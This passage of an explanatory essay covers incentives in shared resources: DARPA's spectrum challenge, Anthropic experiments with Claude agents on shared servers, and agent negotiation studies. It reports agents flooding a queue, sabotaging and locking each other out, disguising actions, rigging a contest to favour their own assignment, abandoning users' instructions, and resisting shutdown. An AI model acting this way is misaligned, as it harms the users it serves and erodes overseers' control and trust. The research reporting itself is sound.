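If any network fell short of the minimum, every network received the lowest network's score. Suppose the minimum is 20 and network A can take a small, medium or large part of the band. In a crowded match, the rivals' radios are close enough that A's signals interfere badly with them, while in a roomy match they are farther away.

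| Part of the band A takes | A's own score | Weakest rival, crowded match | A receives | Weakest rival, roomy match | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 | 21 | 22 | 30 | 22 |
| Medium | 30 | 15 | 15 | 27 | 30 |
| Large | 45 | 5 | 5 | 22 | 45 |

If every network kept its own score, A would always take the large part. Under DARPA's rule, a selfish network does best in the crowded match by taking the small part, because its result depends on keeping the weakest rival above 20. In the roomy match, it can take as much as it likes. Kurien, whose laboratory designed some of the scenarios, writes that several of them tested whether networks could detect when greed was harmless and when congestion required coordination.

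The rule does not protect rivals from losses that leave them above the minimum. If all four rivals in the roomy match score the same, A gains 23 points by moving from the small part to the large one, while the rivals lose 32 between them. The total falls, but A still scores 45. The level of the minimum also matters, because if it were 25 instead of 20, A would do best with the medium part.

Zylinium's software followed this logic closely. Once a second, it checked the weakest team's score. If that score rose above 75% of the minimum, the network took more spectrum, and if it fell back, the network gave up the extra spectrum. In one practice match on a 20-megahertz band, its use jumped from 7 megahertz to 17 and back several times. While it was using the extra spectrum, the network ignored spectrum requests from teams above the minimum but stayed away from the channels of teams below it.

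Later in the same match, a struggling team stopped reporting its score. Zylinium's software then stopped counting that team as part of the match and expanded again when two of the other teams briefly did well. The protection covered only networks that kept sending reports, even though a network in trouble may be the most likely to stop.

*Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes a different test, used at an earlier qualifying event in December 2018. Each network first operated with 5 megahertz of its own, which set its baseline. It then shared an open band with four others, and its evaluation depended on whether all five beat their baselines. In bargaining terms, the fixed share was the disagreement point, and a team passed only if everyone gained. Six of the 15 teams passed, with five attempts each.

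### The final

Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. They played five elimination rounds, each with its own scenario: soldiers moving through a city, disaster relief, a wildfire, a busy shopping mall, and a band that shrank from 20 megahertz to 10 and then 5. After each round, the two lowest-scoring teams played each other and the loser was eliminated. The last five teams then played a deciding round. DARPA (2019) announced that the University of Florida's team, GatorWings, won the $2 million first prize, beating Vanderbilt University's MarmotE by one point. Zylinium came third.

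Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues, who had competed in the challenge, wrote in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020) that under the scoring rule "no team can win simply by being greedy". That was true of the elimination rounds but much less true of the deciding round, because the organisers changed how they converted match scores into tournament points.

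In the elimination rounds, a team's total over all its matches counted. If network A took the large part of a crowded band, everyone in that match received 5, and A fell behind the teams playing in other matches. In the deciding round, all five remaining teams played in every match, and only their rank within each match counted. Taking the large part still left everyone with 5, but the result was now a five-way draw. If A took the small part and received 22 while a bolder rival received 30, A would rank below that rival. Taking the large part was therefore safer, since the worst result was a draw.

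According to Embedded Intelligence Research, Zylinium had spent three years making "a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". It added a mode that deliberately used more spectrum than it needed, to disrupt other teams, and blamed its third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive they would be. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019), members of MarmotE said that altruism was essential for surviving the elimination rounds and full competition was the winning strategy at the end. Shea, who co-led GatorWings, lists "channels to jam" among the settings its radios could adapt.

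DARPA credited GatorWings' success to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. But according to Shea, the rivals changed their strategies so quickly in the last few weeks that the learned system could not keep up, and the team switched to an expert system, which is built from explicit rules.

The gains over fixed assignment were large, but their average size is unclear. RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reported that the competitors had packed 3.5 times more signals into the band than current methods allow. An account of the final reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation puts the increase at 200 or 300% in "some finale match-ups", so the 3.5 figure probably describes good matches rather than typical ones. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported a smaller lead of 50% over human spectrum managers for the December 2018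 demonstration.

### Protecting users who took no part

The rival networks could all communicate over the side channel. DARPA also included older radio systems, known as incumbents, in the matches. These had used the band first and could not change frequency or bargain. In *Incumbent Radio Systems in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Spectrum Collaboration*, Yim, McKeever and Barcklow (2019) describe how their laboratory built them.

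One imitated a satellite ground station 30 kilometres away, whose operator had agreed to share its band as long as the combined interference stayed below a limit. The station measured the interference and sent the readings over the side channel. If the total crossed the limit, the competitors lost points. To end the penalty, they had to keep the interference below a stricter limit for a set time, so it was easier to avoid a violation than to repair one. Zylinium's network responded to a violation by stopping all radio transmissions except short status messages twice a second.

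Another imitated a weather radar. When Wi-Fi moved into the 5-gigahertz band, it disrupted real radars that warn of dangerous winds, because Wi-Fi devices did not properly detect them. In the challenge, networks had to work out when the radar was transmitting and use the gaps. In one scenario, Zylinium's software found a six-second cycle, divided it into tenths of a second and transmitted only in the free ones. In the hardest radar scenario, five copies of its network shared the band and all reached the minimum score. Camelo, Mennes and colleagues report in *An AI-based Incumbent Protection System for Collaborative Intelligent Radio Networks* that their system predicted a radar's transmissions with more than 95% accuracy.

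Zylinium's method depended on information that a real radar might not provide. Its software recognised the radar's pauses because the radar kept reporting its interference level, which was exactly −12 decibels whenever the radar was off. In one match described in Shea's slides, GatorWings had to share the band with a team that failed to protect the radar.

The ground station and the radar were outsiders, like the village below the water companies. They fared better than the village because DARPA penalized networks in points for harming them, and the networks were trying to win points.

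### Ranking users instead of scoring them

The US already has a band with automatic sharing, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, which runs from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz. The military and other existing users have first priority, followed by holders of priority licences and then general users. A central system grants access, and lower-ranked users must clear a frequency when a higher-ranked user needs it, as when a phone network makes way for a navy ship's radar.

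Shea notes that the Citizens Broadband system works on a time scale of about a day and divides the band into fixed 10-megahertz channels, while the challenge networks adjusted within seconds and had no fixed channels. Camelo and colleagues add that a central system is slow to expand and that governments can take years to reassign a band. The central system has an advantage for the navy, though, because it protects the navy regardless of how capable the other radios are or what their owners reward them for.

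The drawback is rigidity. A phone company cannot pay the navy to wait, even if a minute's delay would barely affect the navy and would spare thousands of callers an interruption. Coase would have recognised the problem of a right that is secure but cannot be traded when someone else needs it more.

Engineers have been trying to combine the two approaches. A paper on the website of NTIA, the agency that manages the US government's own use of spectrum, builds on the challenge by proposing bands in which "everyone informs", meaning that existing users would also share information about their needs. The Colosseum has moved to Northeastern University, where Villa, Uvaydov and colleagues used it to study how radar signals affect a mobile network in the Citizens Broadband band (*Twinning Commercial Radio Waveforms in the Colosseum Wireless Network Emulator*, 2023).

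Deciding what to score remains difficult, because a radar could earn a high score and still do its job badly. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) tested a simple rule under which a radar keeps moving to the widest free gap it can detect. The rule scored well, mainly because the scoring formula penalized collisions most heavily. But the radar had to keep changing its frequency and bandwidth, which may be unacceptable for many radar tasks that need a steady signal.

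### Where nobody sets the score

The deciding round in Los Angeles was close to a controlled experiment. The teams and their radios stayed the same, but the ranking rule changed, which gave networks that had been helping their weakest rivals a reason to crowd them out. Shea concludes that "reward structure drives spectrum sharing behaviors". The networks had cooperated because the earlier rules rewarded it, and they stopped when the rules no longer did.

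A regulator could try something similar on the river by letting the two water companies keep the profits from their deal only in months when a gauge at the village showed enough water. Each company's agent would then have to take the village's water into account, even if its instructions never mentioned the village. But this requires an authority with power over both companies. Without one, a company that told its agent to protect the village would give up its gain from the deal.

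DARPA also had an unusually easy problem. It knew in advance who the outsiders were, because it had put them there. Within seconds, a receiver could measure the harm to them and the scorekeeper could deduct points. Damage to crops, by contrast, takes months to appear and may have several causes. Some outsiders are also unknown until they complain, and a scoring penalty cannot protect people the rule-maker has not thought of.

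Wi-Fi interference with the weather radars shows what can happen when devices have a duty to protect other users of the spectrum but are not scored on how well they do it. Wi-Fi devices in that band were supposed to detect radars and avoid interfering with them. A device that missed a radar still worked perfectly well for its owner, and Camelo and colleagues argue that the scheme gave users no incentive to make the protection work.

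Agents might also write the rules themselves, as Rehm's fishing agents did, but then only members can vote on them. Five radio networks that designed their own score would have good reason to include a minimum for each other, but little reason to penalize interference with a satellite station, which would have no vote.

Real companies are probably less ruthless than teams playing for $2 million in a single evening, because they have reputations to protect, can be sued and will meet the same rivals again next year. But as in the deciding round, a phone company can gain from a rival's bad service even when its own hasn't improved, because some customers whose calls keep failing will switch companies.

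## AI agents with conflicting orders on one server

A server can handle only so many jobs at a time, so each user's job takes a place from someone else's. Like radio spectrum, this capacity renews continuously. The scorekeeper in DARPA's challenge gave each radio network a reason to leave room for the weakest one, but most shared servers have no scorekeeper.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments on groups of AI agents, all running on the company's Claude language models. In one, agents selling the same product agreed on minimum prices. In two others, agents shared a machine and had to decide among themselves who could use it and for what.

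### A flooded job queue

In one of these, agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote small programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents sharing a server have the same incentive as the herders on Hardin's pasture. Suppose ten agents share a server that accepts ten jobs a minute and picks among the requests at random. If each agent sends one request a second, each gets one job a minute on average. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second sends 30 of every 39 requests, so it gets 7.7 of the ten jobs on average. Once the other nine do the same, each agent is back to one job a minute, but the server has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If answering requests uses up capacity that could have run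 jobs, each agent ends up with less than one job a minute.

People in the same queue would probably react in different ways, and some would give up and try again later. Anthropic points out that only three things distinguish one agent from another: the underlying model, the software around it and the information it has been working with. Agents that share all three tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave a branch of their code the same name. If one of these agents decides to flood a queue, the rest will probably do the same within minutes.

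Similarity helps agents when they all need to do the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Agents sharing a queue need to differ instead, because a queue works best when they ask at different times.

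Some decision theorists have hoped that copies would cooperate for another reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hammond and colleagues explain that an agent facing a near-copy of itself might expect the copy to make the same choice, and therefore cooperate. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game in which they could talk. Their choices did match, but they all betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards.

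Copies can take turns if they have something to distinguish them, such as the labels in Yuan and colleagues' fishery. A queue could give each agent a numbered time slot, or make each wait a random interval before asking again. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects the result to depend on their prompts, their motivations and how inclined the model is to collaborate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, instead recommends quotas and waiting times that the system enforces. Enforced limits seem safer, since an agent that breaks a voluntary agreement still gets more jobs through.

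### Three rewrites of one program

In the other experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders, whereas the agents in the queue all had the same goal. Each copy had to convert the same Python program, which was running on a server, into a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, none of them had any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

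With every model, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, shutting down rival programs, locking each other out and disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part |
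| Truce | All three agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The agents had reached no resolution when time ran out |

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models ended within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

The 98% makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because a run counts as a truce even if one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. This happened in some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

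The four endings also leave out anyone who depends on the program. If it had been a booking system, a truce after an hour of sabotage could have harmed its customers, who had no part in the dispute, more than a lockout in the first five minutes.

### What the truces cost the users

Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and meant no harm. In many of these runs, they wrote apologies in the project's files, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

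Such a truce leaves the choice of programming language to people. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents made the choice themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In the episode Anthropic describes most fully, the agent told to use Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win such a contest, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

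Unlike the village on the river, which lost because it had no agent, the Go and TypeScript users each had an agent, but it gave up what they had asked for. Whether the deal was bad for them depends on their reservation values. A user who mainly wants a working program may be glad that the agent conceded, since the alternative was more sabotage, but a user whose staff can only maintain Go may have been better off keeping the old Python version. An agent can't tell which kind of user it has from a one-line order to rewrite a program in Go, so it has to ask.

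The contest also measured speed, which may have little to do with what the users needed. Suppose the program is worth $30,000 to the Rust user if it is written in Rust, $50,000 to the Go user if it is in Go and $90,000 to the TypeScript user if it is in TypeScript, and that each gains nothing from the other two languages. If Rust wins, the total gain is $30,000. In a bargain like those Coase described, the TypeScript user could pay the other two $30,000 and $50,000, get the program in TypeScript and still gain $10,000. But an agent can make that bargain only if it knows what the language is worth to its user and has permission to spend the user's money.

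*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that agents should not be able to decide among themselves that a job is finished, and that when their instructions conflict, they should stop work and refer the conflict to a person. It also argues that agents should not have the administrator powers that made lockouts possible. The three users would still have to negotiate, but each would know about the dispute and could decide what to give up. The work would take longer, and people would have to deal with many disputes that agents could have settled harmlessly.

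Training a model to be more accommodating may not help. Anderson describes the trade-offs in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. An agent that holds firmly to its assigned goal is harder for a group to lead astray, but it may take extreme action against anyone in its way. An agent that defers easily to a group avoids such fights but is more likely to abandon its user or join in collusion. Anderson considers it an important open question how readily agents will drop their own task for one a group assigns them.

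### How often agents fight

Anthropic's researchers built the conflict into the experiment, because one program could not satisfy all three orders. The 98% figure describes how fights between Mythos 5 agents end, and there is no estimate of how often fights begin in ordinary use. Each agent also faced copies of the same Claude model, which may have made truces easier to reach. Agents from rival developers might accept a contest less readily, or they might be less likely to all turn to sabotage.

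Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an unplanned case that automated monitoring found in the company's internal use. A faulty setup had started several agents in the same workspace, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Their task was to solve mathematics problems, and their orders did not conflict. Many of them still shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that an automatic safety filter was stopping them.

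Anthropic calls such fights "very rare" and had seen only this instance. That is reassuring about its internal use at the time, when most agents presumably had their own workspace, but it is a poor guide to how often they would happen if agents from many organisations regularly worked on the same systems.

### Why parties fight when a deal would be better

Wars between states pose a similar puzzle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each state damage worth 10. The first state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the second 40 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70. More generally, if the first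 state's chance of winning is p and the damage to the two states, as shares of the land's value, is c₁ and c₂, both prefer a division that gives the first state a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂, a range that widens as the damage from war increases.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal they both prefer to war. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength best and has a reason to exaggerate it. For example, two states might dispute something worth 100, with each expecting to lose 10 by fighting. If the first believes it has an 80% chance of winning and the second puts its own chance at 60%, they will hold out for at least 70 and 50, which add up to more than 100.

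The agents on the server also lacked information, since each began without knowing about the others' orders and mistook the others' work for sabotage. In Fearon's account, states stay uninformed because they gain by bluffing, but these agents could often end the fight by explaining their orders. The Rust agent in the performance contest fits his account better, because it expected to win and had a reason not to say so.

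Another of Fearon's reasons is the inability to commit. A state may reject a good settlement because the other side could break it later, especially if striking first gives an advantage. On the server, an agent could win by locking the others out, so waiting was risky, and the agents had little reason to trust a promise to stop while everyone could still attack. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that anyone could have enforced the contest's result, but the losers kept to it. Agents with more determined principals might not have.

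The last reason is that some things cannot be divided. Fearon thought this mattered less than the other two, because states can usually compensate the loser or take turns. The program on the server was hard to divide because it could hardly run in three languages at once. Drawing lots would have given each user a one-in-three chance of getting their language. The performance contest also picked a single winner, but it favoured Rust.

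Fearon's argument depends on both sides losing something by fighting. An agent that cares only about completing its own rewrite does not mind if the server is unusable, and it gains nothing from a truce under which the program is written in another language. Three such agents have no surplus to divide. A deal makes sense only if they also consider what their users want besides the language, such as a program that works and colleagues who can still log in. Anthropic's example is an order to buy shoes, which carries unstated conditions about size and price. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to consider the other agents' goals. Much of the fighting may therefore have been a mistake of a kind that Fearon's theory of rational states leaves out.

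### Threats and early commitments

In their survey, Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that could have been better for every party, where the parties' interests partly overlap, such as wars, lawsuits and depleted fisheries. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions, as the two driving models did. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, because the systems will communicate better. Conflict could get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its principal's interests against everyone else's.

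An AI system could commit extortion by threatening to publish private information about a person or to disable another AI system. The survey warns that better hacking tools could make such threats easier to make and more common. It also cites an experiment in which language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models the researchers tested showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available.

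Advanced systems may also be able to make commitments they cannot take back. This would help with Fearon's second problem, because a party that cannot break a promise is easier to trust, but it would also make threats more credible. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a research programme on such problems between powerful AI systems. A later agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simple case in which two systems want the same resource and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it.

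If one system commits to demanding 60% and the other finds out in time, the second does best to accept the remaining 40%, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit before either can check on the other, their demands add up to 120% and they end up in a conflict neither wanted. Being smarter does not remove the problem, because each system may have acted sensibly on what it knew. Commitments can also protect those who make them. Hammond and colleagues mention the policy of never negotiating with terrorists, which removes the point of making a threat if people believe it.

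### Making the fight harmless

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for Pareto improvements that parties could accept without predicting how their negotiation would go or agreeing on what would be fair.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it. If both demand it with armies behind them, they fight a war. The countries can instead order their representatives to leave the armies at home, on condition that the other country does the same. A clash of demands is now harmless, but the orders tell each representative to treat it as if it were as bad as war. The numbers give the value to the first country and then to the second:

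| Choices | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives must count it | Without armies, real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same numbers in both versions, so they should behave the same way in both. Whatever they do, neither country ends up worse off, and if they clash, each country gains 4. For example, in the game's only symmetrical equilibrium, each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time. They then clash in one case out of 16, and the change raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The countries can accept the plan without knowing these odds.

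Parties often disagree about what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both suffer badly if both dare. If each player expects the other to swerve without a deal, neither will see a coin toss to decide who swerves as an improvement, even though it sounds fair.

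Their solution is to change all the payoffs by the same formula. In one version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. They replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, so each player now loses only 2 in a crash and gets 4 if both swerve. A player who swerves alone gets 3, and the other still gets 5. Each player still ranks risks in the same order, so the game should play out as before. Some of the new payoffs are possible only if the players pay each other. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

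The agents could have fought over a spare copy of the program and let the winner rewrite the real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes something similar for wars, in which the parties would simulate the war and abide by the result. Fighting over a copy would have protected the live program and kept each agent's chances of winning the same, unlike a speed contest that favoured Rust. Two of the three users would still not have got the language they wanted.

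The idea remains largely theoretical. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use it by default, but sees several ways it could fail. If a clash would do less harm, a party may make bolder demands, and a counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part. The parties may also favour different safe improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt. An early AI system, or the people in charge of it, might already have made a rigid commitment that rules out all of them. The agents on the server also knew much less about each other than the countries in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, which can see each other's orders and know that the representatives must follow them.

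A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the players in the game. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries compete for a sparsely populated desert, and the payoffs cover only the countries, not the people who live there. The improvement would spare those people a war, but one country would still annex them whenever it demanded the desert and its rival yielded, without either parliament having to consult them.

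## AI agents that trade on behalf of employees

The three agents on Anthropic's server had little to trade, because one program could not satisfy all of their orders. Most buying and selling is easier because both sides can gain. Someone with a spare bicycle and someone who needs one mainly have to agree on a price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which AI agents haggled over such things for the company's staff, who then had to hand over the goods.

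### A market in the office chat

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part in December 2025. Each had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person's agent had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped each agent's instructions. One employee's agent used the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as the employee had requested.

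The agents traded in a Slack channel. Software gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had no fixed protocol for bargaining, and none consulted the employee it represented before agreeing to anything. Anthropic says it would not recommend this outside an experiment.

The company ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people would exchange the goods. The employees learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after answering a survey.

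In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned, but the employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

### What the stronger model was worth

Employees got Opus or Haiku at random in the two mixed markets, so the results are good evidence of the model's own effect. The same person closed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. Counting both parties to each deal, the average employee took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market, so two more is a large difference.

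Opus agents also got better prices for the same items. They sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12 and the mean $20.05. If two Haiku agents would have agreed on $20, these estimates give the following prices:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

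A better agent therefore helps its principal mainly at the other side's expense. If both sides upgrade, the price moves by 23 cents.

The extra deals could be different, because a better agent might find trades that a weaker one would miss, but the totals show little sign of this. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, while the three that did not count averaged 199. This is weak evidence because deal numbers vary by chance, but Opus users probably made some of their extra deals in place of Haiku users who wanted to buy or sell the same kind of thing.

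Anthropic acknowledges that the deals were not randomly assigned. If Opus agents were better at spotting promising partners, the price estimates may be somewhat too high. The sale of a broken folding bicycle avoids that problem because the same seller and the same buyer traded it in two markets. The Haiku agent sold it for $38 and the Opus agent for $65. For a lab-grown ruby, the opening price seems to explain much of the difference. The Opus agent asked for $60 and several interested agents bid the price up to $65, while the Haiku agent asked for $40 and a buyer negotiated it down to $35.

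### Losses that people did not notice

In the survey, people rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and either end of the scale meant that the deal favoured one side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages can hide unfair deals, because deals that favour opposite sides can also average out to 4.

The employees also answered a more informative question by ranking the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Employees may well have a modest preference for the better agent's results, but the difference was not obvious to them.

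The participants could also see all four results when they answered. A customer outside the experiment sees only one agent's price and has nothing to compare it with, so a poor agent would be even harder to detect. However, a few dollars on second-hand goods may matter little to people who work at a leading AI company, and they would probably examine a rent or salary more closely.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, including one who wrote "Negotiate hard and lowball at first." Others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1, which may be due to chance.

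The price a seller gave the agent seems to have mattered, while the tone of the instructions did not. Similarly, in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the discount factor given in the prompt explained most of the split. But the wording of prompts may still matter. Employees chose their own instructions, so the aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Liang and Xu also cite a competition of 182,812 negotiations, with prompts written by 286 people, in which prompt strategy appeared to be a central driver of results.

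### Swapping books

An agent cannot get its principal a good deal without knowing what the principal wants, as the duplicate snowboard illustrates. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a second experiment, examined this problem more closely. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Each employee also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare the agent's idea of that person's taste with their actual preferences.

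An agent's ranking of ten books matched that of the employee it represented on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Guessing would match on 50% on average, though Anthropic calls the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Such errors matter more when two agents trade. Suppose two people swap books because each agent believes its principal will prefer the other book, and each agent is right 61% of the time. If the errors are independent, both people end up with a book they prefer in 37% of swaps. In 15%, both would have been happier keeping their own book. In the remaining 48%, one gains and the other loses. The agents would report every swap as a success. Real trades probably go better, because agents will mostly swap when a person strongly prefers one book to the other, and strong preferences should be easier to guess.

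Anthropic found that the agents traded well with what they knew, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the employees they represented. The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

This time, agents told to be tough did slightly better for their principals, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get a book for its principal.

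### When the stronger model does not win

In both experiments, all the agents ran on Claude models and people were trading with colleagues. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to ordinary shopping. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over cars, electronics and property for up to 30 rounds. Both knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale price and was told not to sell below it, while the buyer's agent had a budget it was told not to exceed. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all long outdated.

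Stronger models again generally got better terms, and within one family of Alibaba models, larger versions beat smaller ones in both roles. But the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. With the weakest model, GPT-3.5, as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, buyers and sellers gained about the same amount from a better model. The results may differ because sellers in the shopping experiment knew the wholesale price and buyers did not, which gave a capable seller more information to use.

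Some agents did not follow their instructions. Buyers' agents went over budget or paid more than the retail price, sellers' agents sold below cost, and some pairs repeated themselves until they ran out of rounds. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts on the same products, even though their agents had instructions to find the lowest price. Agents apparently give in sooner when the budget they are given covers the asking price, so richer customers would do better to tell their agents less about how much they can spend.

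In Liang and Xu's experiment, the stronger model did better within one developer's range, but not consistently between developers. When a buyer switched from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini against the same seller, its share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. Google's flagship model took 67% of the surplus as a buyer against other companies' flagships and kept 48% as a seller. Alibaba's flagship was also highly capable, but it kept only 27% as a seller. Project Deal could not have revealed such differences between developers because all its agents came from one developer.

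Greater capability more reliably increased the size of the surplus. Before accounting for delay, pairs of flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus a perfect contract would have yielded, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models. The weakest models also often signed loss-making contracts, which occurred in only 0.6% of negotiations between mid-range models. For someone choosing an agent, avoiding the weakest models may therefore matter more than getting the strongest.

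Researchers at Yale have run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The study will add evidence on how models from different developers negotiate with each other, but the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

### What the other side should know

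The richer buyers' problem is hard to solve because an agent needs some information that would weaken the buyer's position if revealed. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs the second figure to know when to walk away, but if the seller's agent learns it, the seller can hold out for close to $1,000.

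It is less clear what happens when both sides know everything about each other. Nash assumed full knowledge, and in theory it should make a good deal easier to find. Erdogan and colleagues tested this on ten recent models, mostly by letting copies of the same model deal with one another. In the first test, two agents bartered two kinds of goods. They knew either only their own values, or also which good the other preferred, or the other's exact values. A similar test used an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named a single price, without any discussion. There the agents knew either how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked or the exact figures. The table gives the gains as a share of the maximum possible:

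| Test | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Barter | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In one barter between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, more information about each other first raised the agents' combined gain and then lowered it. When the agents knew only their own values, they swapped one unit of each good and got half of the possible gain. When they knew each other's preferences, they swapped two units of each and got all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent gave only one unit for two because it could tell that the other would still gain a little, and the combined gain fell to 75% of what was possible. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with exact values, while GPT-6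 Sol did worse.

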